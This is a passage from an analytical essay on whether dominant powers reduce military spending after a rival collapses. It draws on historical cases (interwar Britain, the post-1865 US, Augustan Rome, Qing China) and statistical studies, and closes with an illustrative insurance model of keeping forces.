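Duncan Weldon's essay for Engelsberg Ideas, *The fourth arm of defence*, puts British government debt at about 25 percent of national income before the First World War and 135 percent after it. Interest cost more than £300 million a year for most of the 1920s. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, told Parliament that he had to pay the interest and the pensions and could not cut education, so the large savings had to come from arms. According to Hansard (1919), the armed services were still taking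 £1.87 million of the £4.44 million the government spent each day.

Ministers adopted the Ten-Year Rule to save money, but its forecast about threats was still a good one. No great war began before 1929, and with Germany disarmed, there was little reason in 1919 to expect one.

### Equality with the United States

Before the First World War, Britain had tried to match the next two navies combined. In 1920 Walter Long, the First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister for the navy), said only that the British navy should not be inferior to any other. DesRosiers points out that Britain's navy was still larger than the next two European navies combined. The new "one-power standard" mattered because it meant accepting equality with the United States.

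Even matching one other navy could be expensive. By the autumn of 1920 the United States and Japan were both set on building more warships. In 1921 Britain reduced the number of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) it kept in full commission from 20 to 16, but it also announced four enormous new ones. The former prime minister Herbert Asquith objected that matching another navy invited a new arms race. He wanted a navy that could protect the empire against any "reasonable, calculable risk", which is close to a definition of threat-tracking. The one-power standard instead required the British fleet to match that of the United States, a country Britain did not expect to fight.

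The Washington Naval Conference, which met from November 1921 to February 1922, ended this competition in capital ships. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to abandon their existing programmes, to build almost no capital ships for ten years, and to keep their battle fleets in fixed proportions. Britain and the United States would have equal tonnage, and Japan would have three-fifths as much as either. Britain still had more capital ships than the United States in 1923, 22 to 18 by DesRosiers's count, but each had 18 in 1931.

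Britain was the only leading naval power in these cases to give up its superiority by agreement, but it gave up less than the terms suggest. Of the 24 capital ships it agreed to scrap, four existed only as designs, and it had already decided to get rid of another 16. Gamble (1993) notes in *Decline of the Dreadnought* that Britain also won the right to build two new battleships.

At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Britain refused any limit on the number of its cruisers, the smaller warships that protected its trade. Britain had 51 cruisers in 1922, while the United States had nine and Japan had 12. Lloyd George told his negotiators to let the conference collapse rather than give way on this. Britain also kept Singapore out of a ban on new naval bases in the Pacific. Leopold Amery, who became First Lord of the Admiralty later in 1922, estimated that the agreement saved £15–20 million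 a year.

Historians disagree about why Britain accepted the American plan. Most stress its economic weakness. Gamble thinks the Cabinet had also stopped believing that battleships would decide future naval wars, after arguments about the Battle of Jutland and the submarine. In his view, it overruled the Admiralty. DesRosiers says the plan contained much of what the Admiralty had wanted for two years. Gamble had the better evidence, since he used Cabinet and Admiralty records that were still closed when DesRosiers wrote. But the navy could have welcomed a limit on American and Japanese building and still disliked a ten-year break in building that would leave its own shipyards idle.

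Schake, who has written a history of how the United States replaced Britain as the leading power, calls the agreement an American triumph in which President Warren Harding traded away a building programme that was losing support at home. If she is right, Britain gave up its formal lead partly to stop ships that the United States might never have finished. But British ministers could not count on that, and they faced their own reluctant public. The Navy League, the main lobby for a big fleet, had lost much of its influence. *Disarmament, collective security and internationalism* quotes Patrick Hannon, a member of Parliament who resigned from the League in late 1921, calling it "the laughing stock of the country".

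The Washington Conference also ended Britain's alliance with Japan. In its place, Britain, Japan, France and the United States promised to respect one another's rights in the Pacific and to consult in a crisis. Losing the alliance probably hurt Britain more than losing the battleships did, because Japan was the naval power it worried about most for the next decade.

### The Geddes cuts

A few days after the conference ended, a committee on public spending under Sir Eric Geddes, a former First Lord, proposed cutting another £21 million from the naval budget. It claimed that the navy had about 33,000 more people than it needed, based on a comparison with the number of people per ship in 1914.

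Amery called this a "statistical mare's-nest". In 1914 the navy had kept a large reserve fleet with very small crews, and it had since scrapped nearly all of those ships. Its bases and schools ashore needed as many people as before, so the number of people per ship was bound to rise.

After 1815 Britain dismissed its sailors and kept its big ships in harbour. In 1922 the Admiralty did the opposite. It gave up old ships and tried to protect training and research, hoping that better people and methods would make up for its lost lead in equipment. This was probably sensible when ships went out of date quickly. Naval spending fell from £76 million in 1921 to £58 million in 1922, although the Washington agreement and the end of some wartime costs account for part of the fall.

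### How the Ten-Year Rule ended

The rule originally allowed some preparation. Ramsay MacDonald, then prime minister, told the Commons in 1924 that it required the services to provide for expanding their trained units in an emergency, according to Hansard (1924). In 1928 Winston Churchill, as chancellor, persuaded the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the government on strategy, to make the rule renew itself. The Cabinet's *The Basis of Service Estimates* (1928) records the committee's recommendation to assume that "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years". The committee would review the assumption every year, and any department with doubts had a duty to ask for an earlier review.

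The 1928 version of the Ten-Year Rule gets more blame for the cuts than it deserves. Naval spending had already fallen to its new level by 1923, and it stayed between £50 million and about £60 million a year until 1934. *The Triumph of Treasury Control and the Ten-Year Rule, 1925–26* finds that Churchill cut military budgets far less than the governments before and after him did, and that he cut the services' plans rather than their existing strength.

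But Churchill did play down the remaining threat. The International Churchill Society (2012) quotes a letter in which he asked the prime minister, "why should there be a war with Japan?" The navy took Japan more seriously and measured its fleet against the Japanese one.

Britain dropped the rule in March 1932, after Japan had seized Manchuria and attacked Shanghai. The assumption of ten years' peace had been wrong since September 1929, ten years before Britain went to war with Germany, though almost nobody could have known it then. Britain had seven and a half years left to rearm, but it moved slowly for the first three. When the Cabinet dropped the rule, it noted that this did not justify spending more without regard to the economic crisis. The Chiefs of Staff warned of serious deficiencies throughout the armed forces, according to The National Archives' *Extract from a review dated 1935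 covering defence policy, 1923-1935 (AIR 20/32)* (1935). Large spending increases began only in 1935.

By then rebuilding took longer. *Introductory*, a chapter of the official history of British war production, describes how the arms industry had shrunk. The shipbuilding workforce had halved since the early 1920s, mainly because of a long slump in the industry. Only one of the four great private arms firms of 1913 survived in 1934. The state arsenal at Woolwich had gone from 65,000 workers in 1918 to fewer than 7,000. One aircraft company had tried to stay in business by making steel beer barrels. In 1936 the army had 375 tanks, of which 304 were officially obsolete.

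The navy was in better shape than the army or the air force. On paper, it still had enough ships to face the Japanese fleet, though many were old. DesRosiers describes its decline as mostly relative, because new naval powers had appeared. Maiolo (2014), in *Did the Royal Navy Decline between the Two World Wars?*, calls the decline a "persistent myth" and stresses the Admiralty's efforts to hold back other navies. The cruiser figures support DesRosiers, since Japan went from 12 cruisers to 37 between 1922 and 1931, while Britain went only from 51 to 53.

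Britain rearmed considerably before the war. Military spending rose from 2.8 percent of national income in 1934–35 to 7.7 percent in 1938–39. In September 1938 only six of the air force's 26 fighter squadrons for home defence had the most modern aircraft, but a year later 26 of 39 did. British forces had shrunk promptly as the German threat receded but grew slowly when it returned, much as they had in response to France in the mid-nineteenth century.

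### The United States after 1865

The Union had about a million soldiers when the main Confederate armies surrendered in spring 1865, and it sent about 800,000 of them home by November. Congress set the regular army at roughly 54,000 in 1866 and then cut it in stages. By 1880 the army had about 27,000 soldiers. The navy shrank from nearly 700 vessels, many of them merchant ships bought to blockade the South, to about 50 in active service by 1870.

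The US Army was larger in 1880 than in 1860, when it had about 16,000 soldiers, but the population had also grown by about 60 percent. The number of soldiers per head was almost exactly the same as before the Civil War, so the increase does not suggest a ratchet effect.

No other case here involves such a complete collapse. The Confederacy ceased to exist, and the United States regained its territory. The foreign threats were smaller, and the United States kept troops where it still saw a threat. France had sent an army to Mexico to support Emperor Maximilian, so the United States sent about 50,000 soldiers to Texas while demobilizing elsewhere. France withdrew its army by early 1867. Britain still held Canada, and Americans were angry that British shipyards had built raiding ships for the Confederacy. The two countries agreed in 1871 to settle that dispute by arbitration.

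Most of the remaining American soldiers occupied the South or fought Native American nations in the West. Neither task required an army as large as a European one.

Disarming did the United States very little harm. In 1873 Spain captured the *Virginius*, a ship carrying arms to rebels in Cuba, and executed some of the Americans on board. The American fleet that gathered off Florida was embarrassingly slow and out of date, but the two governments settled the matter without a war. By the early 1880s even Chile had better warships than the United States. Nobody took advantage of this, because an invader would have had to cross an ocean and then conquer a very large country. Disarming would have been reckless for a state that bordered France or Russia.

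Congress first funded modern steel warships in 1883 and ocean-going battleships in 1890, although no European navy had become much more likely to attack in the meantime. Wealth, trade and ambition drove the build-up more than any threat did, so the threat-tracking hypothesis explains the earlier American cuts better than it explains the build-up.

### Rome after Actium

In 31 BC Octavian, later called Augustus, defeated Mark Antony and Cleopatra in a sea battle at Actium, on the west coast of Greece. The two sides in this civil war had about sixty legions between them, and Augustus kept 28. A legion had roughly 5,000 men at full strength, although many had fewer by the time of the battle.

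Augustus took care over how he dismissed the rest. In the *Res Gestae*, his own account of his achievements, he claims that about 500,000 citizens served under him during his career, and that he settled more than 300,000 of them in colonies or sent them back to their home towns. He says he paid 860 million sesterces for the land he gave to veterans. A decade before Actium, he had taken farms in Italy for his soldiers without paying the owners, which helped start a war.

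Augustus also made the remaining army permanent. In principle, the Roman Republic had raised legions for particular wars, although some served for many years. Augustus fixed the length of service at 16 years, and later at 20. In AD 6 he set up a treasury, funded by taxes on inheritances and auctions, to pay soldiers when they retired. Rome halved its legions, but it also made a new commitment to military spending.

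Much of the army's purpose was internal. Roman generals had built up the sixty legions to fight one another, not foreign enemies, and a general could raise more as long as there were poor veterans who hoped for land. A regular army that swore loyalty to one man and relied on him for pay and retirement money made this harder. The historian Cassius Dio, writing more than two centuries later, invented a speech in which Augustus's adviser Maecenas recommends a standing army. Maecenas warns that if all men of military age keep arms and train for war, they will always cause civil wars. He also says that the empire's frontiers are too far away to defend with soldiers raised at the last minute. The speech is evidence of how a later senator understood the system, rather than of what Augustus said.

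The legions' positions support both reasons. The historian Tacitus lists 25 legions in AD 23, none of them in Italy. Eight were on the Rhine, six in the Balkans and along the Danube, and four in Syria, facing Parthia, the one large state on Rome's borders. Those 18 could fight foreign enemies, and their distance from Rome and from each other also made a coup harder. Three were in Spain, which Augustus had finished conquering in 19 BC. Spain had no dangerous neighbour, so their main job must have been to control the province.

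Parthia doesn't explain the size of Augustus's army very well either. He made a settlement with Parthia in 20 BC and then used his legions to conquer land in the Alps, the Balkans and Germany. Much of this force served ambition, as the American battleships of the 1890s did. Augustus had kept a large standing army but had very little ability to expand it. After German tribes destroyed three legions in AD 9, he had trouble finding recruits, enlisted freed slaves, and never replaced the lost legions.

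### Qing China after the Zunghars

The Zunghars were a western Mongol people whose state in Central Asia fought the Qing, China's ruling dynasty, on and off from the 1690s. Qing armies destroyed the state between 1755 and 1757, and massacres and disease killed much of the Zunghar population. Russia was the only other large power on China's land frontier, and treaties of 1689 and 1727 kept the two at peace.

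The Qing did not disarm. They kept about 800,000 soldiers, in the hereditary "banner" forces and a larger Chinese army called the Green Standard. In the early 1780s the Qianlong emperor added more than 60,000 soldiers, although his minister Agui warned that they would be a permanent expense. By headcount, the Qing are the best example of persistence among the four.

In *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), the historian Tonio Andrade argues that this army declined in quality because China had become too secure. He finds that Chinese forces could match European ones in the seventeenth century. They drove the Dutch from Taiwan in 1662 and took a Russian fort on the Amur river in the 1680s. Frequent war had forced Chinese states to copy and improve guns, forts and drill.

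After the Zunghar defeat, China had few serious wars for about eighty years, and Andrade argues that its soldiers lost practice and its officials lost interest in new weapons. European states kept fighting one another during much of that time, and they developed lighter field guns and began to use mathematics to predict a shot's path. When Britain attacked China in 1839, a fairly small British force beat the Qing repeatedly.

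One objection is that the Qing were hardly at peace. They invaded Burma in the 1760s, fought an expensive war in the Jinchuan mountains of western Sichuan in the 1770s, invaded Vietnam in 1788, and sent an army across the Himalayas against Nepal in 1792. From 1796 to 1804 they fought the White Lotus rebels in central China. Andrade replies that few of these enemies had weapons or organization that could push the Qing to improve. That is plausible, but it makes the argument harder to test, because when a war failed to improve the army, one can almost always say the enemy wasn't challenging enough.

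Other explanations do not depend on security. Yingcong Dai's *The White Lotus War* (2019) describes commanders who let the fighting drag on because they were profiting from it, which suggests that corruption caused much of the damage. The Qing also kept taxes low, and Britain had begun to industrialize. In the war of 1839–42, Britain used the *Nemesis*, an iron steamer that could tow sailing warships up Chinese rivers. Even a well-trained Qing army of the 1750s would have struggled against it.

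Europe's history suggests a change to Andrade's argument. The great powers of Europe hardly fought each other between 1815 and 1854, but Britain and France kept improving their fleets because they still had rivals to watch. Perhaps China's army declined less from a lack of fighting than from a lack of any neighbour worth copying. If so, a dominant power could keep all its soldiers and still lose its lead to a distant state that its planners hardly think about.

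### The problem of choosing cases

Together with the three better-known cases, these make seven, which is too few to support a general rule. The choice of cases also affects the result. Russia kept perhaps 800,000 soldiers after it helped defeat Napoleon, and the new German Empire kept about 400,000 after it defeated France in 1871. Adding those two would make persistence look much more common. Excluding them because other great powers still surrounded them would also mean excluding Britain after 1918, when Japan and the United States were both expanding their navies.

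A rival's collapse is rarely complete. Rome still faced Parthia after Antony's defeat, and Germany rearmed within twenty years of its own. Of the rivals considered here, only the Confederacy and the Zunghar state disappeared for good. The United States then reduced its number of soldiers, while China increased its number.

People also remember disarmament that ended badly better than disarmament that did no harm. Tinline (2026), in *What Britain can learn from its struggle to rearm in the 1930s*, uses the British case to think about defence today, as Weldon's essay does. The Lexington Institute, an American research group, presents the Ten-Year Rule as an example of leaders being too sure they would have enough warning. The American army of the 1870s was far weaker than those of other great powers, but it rarely appears in these arguments because no disaster followed. Peden warns that historians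 may judge the British policies of the 1920s unfairly in the light of later events.

This makes disarmament look more dangerous than it usually is, and may also make it look more common. A writer looking for the causes of a disaster will notice the cuts that came before it, but is likely to overlook a power that stayed armed for fifty years and had no disaster, even if it wasted a great deal of money. Andrade's argument has a similar weakness, since China's defeat in 1842 is the reason historians examine its eighteenth-century army so closely. A fairer test would choose its states and years before looking at the outcomes.

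## Does military spending follow threats across many countries and years?

Countries in more danger usually spend more on their armed forces, but there is little statistical evidence that a country cuts its spending when its own danger recedes. The studies behind this finding avoid some of the problems with choosing cases because they include every country and year with usable data, covering long uneventful periods as well as disasters.

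In exchange, they need a number for the threat to each country in each year, and nobody records one.

### Measuring a threat

The most obvious measure of threat is how much a country's rivals spend on their forces. A researcher first has to decide who the rivals are, because spending figures don't reveal intentions. Judged by spending alone, the United States would be the greatest threat to Canada. Even with the right list of rivals, a correlation between their spending and the country's own is hard to interpret. If two neighbours increase spending at the same time, either could be responding to the other, or both could be spending more because their economies are growing.

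Another way to measure threat is to count past conflicts. Political scientists often use a list of "militarized interstate disputes", in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. But a strong army may deter the disputes that would have shown the threat. A country with a hostile neighbour and a heavily guarded border might go thirty years without a dispute. It would look safe in the data, and it would seem to have kept its large army out of habit after an earlier war.

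*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) estimates the size of this deterrent effect using data from 161 countries over 75 years. A 12 percent rise in military spending, about the average yearly change in the data, goes with a 2 percent lower likelihood of conflict ten years later, relative to the usual risk. The true effect may be larger, because governments also arm when they expect a war, which makes arming look more dangerous than it is.

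Most of the reduction was in civil wars. For conflicts between states, Benmelech and Monteiro found no clear effect when they compared individual countries over time. When they looked at pairs of countries, an 11 percent rise in joint spending was associated with a 5.3 percent lower risk of conflict ten years later, but only if they counted indirect conflicts, such as one country supporting the other's enemies. The data on pairs contain just 61 conflicts.

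Researchers who count disputes probably miss some threats because of deterrence, though they don't seem to miss many for the average country. The United States and the Soviet Union were not average. They spent four decades preparing to fight each other and never fought a direct war, so a count of their past wars would badly understate how dangerous each was to the other.

Researchers can also predict a country's risk of conflict from facts available beforehand, which avoids treating a quiet border as proof of safety. But the prediction depends on the model, and many of the facts used, such as which countries share a border, hardly change from decade to decade.

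### The predicted chance of a fatal dispute

The economist William Nordhaus and the political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett used this last approach in *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures* (2012). Their study covers 165 countries from 1950 to 2000.

They first estimated the probability that each pair of countries would have a fatal dispute, meaning a militarized dispute in which at least one soldier died. Their model drew on realist theories of international relations, which stress factors such as relative power and alliances, and on liberal theories, which stress democracy and trade. They then combined the risks from all of a country's possible opponents into one figure for the threat it faced each year.

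Next they tested how well this figure explained military spending after allowing for arms races, the behaviour of friendly countries, actual fighting, democracy and national output, which can also affect spending. A rich country can afford more of everything, and a country at war has to pay for the fighting, which is different from arming because it expects a war.

They found that a rise of one percentage point in the predicted probability of a fatal dispute led to a 3 percent increase in military spending. If that holds for larger changes, a rise of ten points would increase spending by about a third, and a fall of ten points would reduce it by about a quarter. Democracies spent less than other countries, and democracy also reduced spending indirectly by making conflict with some states less likely.

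This is the best statistical evidence that military spending follows threats, but it is hard to apply to a dominant power. By the same arithmetic, the predicted probability would have had to fall by nearly 15 percentage points to explain the American budget cut of about a third between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s. It may not have fallen that far, because the measure counts a border clash that kills one soldier the same as the start of a nuclear war. The Soviet collapse removed a small chance of an enormous war but left most of the risk of small wars. It also replaced one possible opponent with fifteen, so a model that combines the risks from every pair of countries could show a rise.

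Predicted risk can also differ from the risk officials perceive. In 1950, Truman went from cutting the military budget to rearming within a few months, but a measure of risk built from borders, alliances and relative power would have changed very little in that time.

In *Forecasting military expenditure* (2014), Tobias Böhmelt and Vincenzo Bove used the same model to test how much each variable helped predict military spending, rather than how well the variables explained it after the fact. A country's past spending, institutions and economy helped most. Its security environment helped too, but less. Dropping the weakest predictors made the model slightly more accurate.

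Past spending would predict current spending well under either hypothesis. If a country has had a dangerous neighbour for thirty years, last year's budget probably already reflects the threat. Adding the current threat to a forecast based on past spending would then improve it little, even if the threat is the reason for the whole budget.

### When threats fall

Nordhaus and his colleagues assumed that a fall in threat affects military spending as much as an equal rise. Rosella Cappella Zielinski, Benjamin Fordham and Kaija Schilde tested that assumption in *What goes up, must come down?*, using data on many countries' military spending since the Second World War.

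The idea behind the test, in simplified form, is to split changes in threat into rises and falls:

change in spending = *a* × (rise in threat) + *b* × (fall in threat) + other influences

Here a fall in threat is a negative number, so a positive *b* means that spending falls when threat falls. If spending tracks threat, *a* and *b* should both be positive and about the same size. If military budgets rise more easily than they fall, *a* should be clearly larger than *b*.

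Cappella Zielinski and colleagues found no evidence that changes in threat were related to changes in spending in the short run. They also found little evidence of a long-run relationship, in which spending might take years to adjust to a new level of threat. Threat seemed to explain why some countries spent more than others, but not why a given country spent more in some years than in others.

This counts against threat-tracking, but it doesn't support the ratchet effect either. The ratchet effect requires spending to rise before it can stay high, and the researchers found no reliable rise when threats grew. Failing to find an effect is also weaker evidence than showing that there is none. If the measure of threat is inaccurate, it will tend to hide real responses, especially within a single country, where the true threat may change only slightly from year to year.

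The economy had a clearer effect. Recessions cut military spending by more than growth raised it, so budgets could take a long time to recover after a downturn. A recession helped persuade Truman to lower his cap on military spending in 1949, and another added to the demand for a peace dividend in the early 1990s. Some of what looks like disarmament after a rival's collapse may be a slow recovery from a recession.

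### How both results can be true

The table uses invented numbers for three countries with economies of the same size. It shows each country's predicted chance of having a fatal dispute in a year, and its military spending, in two successive decades.

| | Threat, first decade | Threat, second decade | Spending, first decade | Spending, second decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2% | 6% | 12 | 11 |
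| Country B | 12% | 8% | 14 | 14 |
| Country C | 24% | 20% | 19 | 20 |

Country C faces a much higher threat than Country A in both decades. On average, its threat is 18 points higher and it spends 70 percent more, or roughly 3 percent more for each extra point of threat. A researcher who compared these countries would conclude that threat has a strong effect on spending.

But a researcher who followed each country over time would find no sign that spending follows threats. Country A became less safe and spent slightly less. Country B became safer and spent the same, and Country C became safer and spent slightly more.

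The two studies are compatible if the 3 percent estimate comes mostly from differences between countries. A government may base the size of its army on lasting facts about its position, such as a long border with a stronger state, and pay little attention to small changes. Or the countries may differ in some way the researcher has not measured. For example, Country C may have had a military government long ago that made enemies of its neighbours and also built up a powerful officer corps.

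For predicting what a power does after its rival collapses, comparing the same country over time is more useful than comparing different countries, because it shows how spending changes when a country's own danger falls. Knowing that Switzerland spends less than Israel doesn't help much in predicting what the United States would do after 1991.

Comparisons over time can also miss the clearest response to a fallen threat. Benmelech and Monteiro show that world military spending fell broadly from the early 1990s until 2001. Researchers often add a separate term for each year to their models to remove worldwide trends that might distort the results. If the end of the Cold War made many countries safer at once and they cut spending together, those terms would absorb much of the cut, and the model would estimate the effect of threat only from what was left.

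### The nineteenth century

In *Preparing for War* (2017), the political scientist von Hagen-Jamar found that countries between 1816 and 1913 responded to changes in their own security. His main models account for lasting differences between countries, so a permanently bad neighbourhood like Country C's would not be enough to produce his results.

He used two measures of threat. One was the total capabilities of a country's rivals, based on their share of the world's military and economic resources. The other was the number of militarized disputes the country was predicted to have that year. He also separated democracies, where most men could vote in competitive elections, from other states.

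Von Hagen-Jamar finds that democracies spent more on their militaries when they could expect more disputes, but did not clearly respond to the strength of their rivals. He estimates that their military spending was about 50% higher with one extra expected dispute a year. Other states responded to their rivals' strength but not to the predicted number of disputes. These results support his summary, that democracies respond more to threats, only when threat is measured by expected disputes.

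His explanation is that voters notice wars more than gradual changes in the balance of power. A democratic leader therefore has a strong reason to prepare for a likely war, but can win more votes with schools or lower taxes when no war is likely. A leader who depends on a small group may spend on the army to keep its officers loyal, whatever is happening abroad. This explanation fits some cases better than others. Voters pressed for demobilization in 1945, but Britain's naval scares of the 1880s were about gradual changes in the balance of power.

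His estimates also suggest that spending might change slowly after a rival's collapse, because most of a country's spending in one year carried over to the next. Suppose an undemocratic state loses its only rival, which had a fifth of the world's capabilities. The estimates imply that the state's spending would fall by about 5 percent in the first year and eventually by about 28 percent. Half of that fall would take more than four years, so looking only at the first year or two would miss most of it.

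These numbers are fragile. The effect of rivals' strength disappears when von Hagen-Jamar measures military spending as a share of national output instead of in total, and the output figures for the period are estimates. The study is a working paper, and one passage still gives the years of the data as 1951–1999, presumably left over from other work.

If the nineteenth-century result is right, alliances may partly explain why Cappella Zielinski and colleagues found so little after 1945. Von Hagen-Jamar chose the earlier period partly because security policy after the Second World War depended so much on alliances, which can replace military spending. A small NATO member facing a growing Soviet threat could rely on American forces rather than buy its own. But the United States provided those forces, so alliances explain its allies' behaviour better than its own.

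### Spending after great wars

*War Making and State Making* (Rasler and Thompson, 1985) tested the ratchet effect using spending and tax figures for Britain from 1700, the United States from 1792, France from 1815 and Japan from 1878, all ending in about 1980.

The method treats a war as an interruption. The researcher first describes how spending normally moves from year to year, including its tendency to stay near last year's level, then adds a term for the war and tests whether spending later returned to its old path or stayed on a new one. A temporary increase means that the war was expensive, and a permanent increase is called a ratchet.

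Rasler and Thompson found that most wars between states caused temporary changes, while global wars, the longest and largest contests among the great powers, tended to cause abrupt and permanent ones. This is good evidence that global wars enlarge the state, because the pattern holds across several countries and they compared global wars with smaller ones.

It is weaker evidence that great wars enlarge armies. The permanent increase could be in pensions, interest on war debt or taxes that the government never repealed. In Britain, total government spending stayed up after the First World War, but defence spending did not. The United States kept a larger military after 1945, but it also acquired a new great rival within a few years. Looking for a lasting change after the date of the war can't separate the war's effect on American forces from the Cold War's. The study's American figures also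 stop in 1980, before the Soviet Union collapsed.

Paul Diehl and Gary Goertz studied the major powers' military allocations in *Trends in Military Allocation Since 1816* (1985). About all one can safely say about the ratchet effect in military budgets is the paper's subtitle, "What Goes Up Does Not Always Come Down". Long-run trends complicate any study of so long a period. Military spending rose steadily in most countries during the nineteenth century as populations and economies grew, so it would usually have been higher ten years after a war than ten years before it, even if the war had changed nothing.

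How a war ends may also matter. In *War, Stalemate, and Military Spending*, Caruso and Xiang studied all states from 1886 to 1989 and found that wars that ended in stalemate raised military spending. This is roughly what we would expect if spending follows threats, since a stalemate leaves the enemy standing, as it did in Korea. But a stalemate can also destroy a great deal on both sides, and in their theoretical model, Caruso and Xiang use that destruction to explain the higher spending. So the result doesn't prove that governments were reacting to a surviving enemy.

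### The United States by itself

Studying one country avoids the problem of comparing Switzerland with Israel, and the American figures are good. The most recent such study, *The Fiscal Legacy of War* (Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano, 2025), examines American budgets from 1931 to 2002, but it is mainly about where the money went after military cuts. It builds on a 2016 study by Roel Beetsma, Alex Cukierman and Massimo Giuliodori, who found that cuts in military spending, especially after the Second World War, led to lasting increases in transfer payments such as pensions and unemployment benefits.

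Granese and colleagues separated rises in military spending from falls, and years of healthy economic growth from other years. When military spending fell by one percent of national output, transfers rose by about 0.2 percent of output in growth years and about 0.12 percent in weaker years. When military spending rose in growth years, transfers fell by only about 0.03 percent. Transfers therefore responded much more to military cuts than to build-ups.

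Taxes also showed a ratchet effect. Over the whole period, when military spending rose by one percent of output, federal taxes rose by about a quarter of one percent. When it fell by as much, taxes fell by only about 0.04 percent. The paper's conclusion lists taxes among the things that increased after cuts in good years, but its own table shows them falling slightly. Either way, little of the peace dividend went to tax cuts. Some went to transfers, and much of the rest probably reduced borrowing, as Truman wanted after 1945.

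These results probably depend mostly on the demobilization after World War II. Military spending fell by about 33 percent of national output between fiscal 1945 and fiscal 1947, compared with about 3 percent between 1986 and 2000. The calculation uses changes in shares of output, so the first fall counts for far more than the second. The paper also finds, surprisingly, that in bad years a rise in military spending went with an equally large rise in transfers. That result is much weaker when the researchers include the early 1930s, so it may depend on a handful of unusual years.

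Granese and colleagues study what followed changes in military spending, and assume that wars and international tension caused those changes. Their work gives good evidence of a ratchet in taxes and social spending, but it can't show whether the military budget fell because a threat had gone.

Tüzün's master's thesis in economics, *The US Demand for Defense Spending* (2018), comes closer. It examines what explained the American defence burden after the Cold War. Tüzün estimated the same relationship repeatedly over a moving window of years to see when each influence became stronger or weaker.

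The previous level of the burden generally had a large effect, which he attributes to institutional inertia. The defence burdens of Russia and China became important only after 2000. From 2012, when American policy turned towards Asia, he found no significant effect for Russia but growing evidence of rivalry with China. If he is right, the United States did not adjust its defence burden to either of its two most likely future rivals in the decade after the Soviet collapse, but then began to respond to both.

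There are reasons to be careful with this evidence. China's defence burden stayed near 2 percent of output throughout the period, while its military spending rose almost eightfold after inflation between 1994 and 2016. An American planner worried about China would have looked at the rise in spending. The thesis uses quarterly data, but SIPRI publishes annual figures, so the thesis must have filled in the Chinese and Russian numbers between years. The American burden rose in the 2000s while the United States was fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq. Russia's burden rose at about the same time for its own reasons, so the two could move together without either country responding to the other.

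Inertia is also a poor test of whether military spending stayed high. The American defence burden halved between 1986 and 2000, but it had a great deal of inertia because it fell gradually, and each year's burden would have been a good predictor of the next year's.

### Thousands of observations, five collapses

The studies together contain many thousands of observations, but very few concern a dominant power that had just lost its main rival. For each study, the table lists the defeats or collapses with American or British data from both before and after.

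| Study | Years | Collapses included |
|---|---|---|
| Rasler and Thompson | Britain from 1700 and the United States from 1792, both to 1980 | 1815, 1865, 1918, 1945 |
| Von Hagen-Jamar | 1816–1913 | 1865 |
| Caruso and Xiang | 1886–1989 | 1918, 1945 |
| Granese and colleagues | 1931–2002, United States only | 1945, 1991 |
| Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett | 1950–2000 | 1991 |
| Cappella Zielinski and colleagues | Since the Second World War | 1991 |
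| Tüzün | From about 1992, United States only | None |

The studies' date ranges leave out some relevant periods. Von Hagen-Jamar has the best evidence that states responded to changes in threat, but his figures begin in 1816, after Britain had sent home much of its navy, and end a year before the First World War. Nordhaus and his colleagues start in 1950, after the United States had demobilized and just before it rearmed.

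The study covers 165 countries over 51 years, which gives at most about 8,400 observations. Only nine of these, or about one in a thousand, are of the United States after the Soviet collapse, for the years 1992 to 2000. Those nine are not separate tests, since they all follow the same event. If the United States had kept its whole Cold War budget in the 1990s, or cut it to the level of 1939, the average for all countries would hardly have changed.

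The average might not apply to a dominant power. Most countries have a stronger neighbour or ally, and much of their military policy is about coping with the neighbour or relying on the ally. A dominant power can afford forces well beyond what its own defence requires, and it often has commitments to other states that don't end when its rival collapses. That could make it slower to disarm than other countries, but it also has more to cut and more warning time, which could make it faster.

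None of these studies measures hypothetical rivals either. If the United States kept forces in the 1990s because its planners feared a challenger in 2020, a statistical model would show a low threat and unexplained spending. The result would be the same if shipyards and their members of Congress had protected the spending, so the data can't distinguish a reason that might be prudent from one that might be wasteful.

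Researchers could learn more by using declassified intelligence estimates and war plans to measure what officials believed at the time. The inflated American estimates of the Soviet army in 1948, for example, were the numbers Truman had when he decided how much to spend.

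## Why would a power without a rival keep arming?

A power whose main rival has collapsed can still have a good reason to keep its forces, since a new rival might emerge before it could rebuild them. Paying to maintain them each year is like paying an insurance premium against that risk.

### Forces as insurance

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real country. Keeping a force costs *c* a year. Each year there is a probability *h* that a rival appears, and dealing with that rival costs *M* even if the power is prepared. An unprepared power loses a further *L* for every year by which its rebuild time, *r*, exceeds its warning time, *w*. The power should keep the force if

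*c* + *hM* < *h*(*M* + *L*(*r* − *w*))

The left side is the expected yearly cost of keeping the force, and the right side is the expected yearly cost of cutting it.

Suppose *c* is 1, *M* is 20, *L* is 10 and *r* is eight years. The yearly chance of a new rival is 2 percent, or one every fifty years on average.

| | Cost of keeping the force | Cost of cutting it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
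| Five years' warning | 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.4 | 0.02 × (20 + 10 × 3) = 1.0 | Cut |
| Two years' warning | 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.4 | 0.02 × (20 + 10 × 6) = 1.6 | Keep |
| Two years' warning, but keeping the force doubles the chance of a rival | 1 + 0.04 × 20 = 1.8 | 0.02 × (20 + 10 × 6) = 1.6 | Cut |

In the first two rows, the loss from facing a rival while prepared is the same on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. The power only has to compare the premium of 1 with the expected loss from being late, which is 0.6 with five years' warning and 1.2 with two. The prospect of a terrible war therefore justifies keeping the force only if the force would make that war less terrible or less likely.

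If keeping the force provokes others, the losses from facing a rival no longer cancel out of the comparison. With two years' warning, a rise in the chance of a rival from 2 to 3 percent would be enough to erase the advantage of keeping the force.

A power can also pay to rebuild faster. Suppose it has two years' warning and spends 0.3 a year on shipyards, weapon designs and a core of trained officers, which cuts its rebuild time from eight years to five. Its expected cost is then 0.3 + 0.02 × (20 + 10 × 3) = 1.3, less than the cost of keeping the whole force or cutting all of it. This is the basic case for what American planners called reconstitution.

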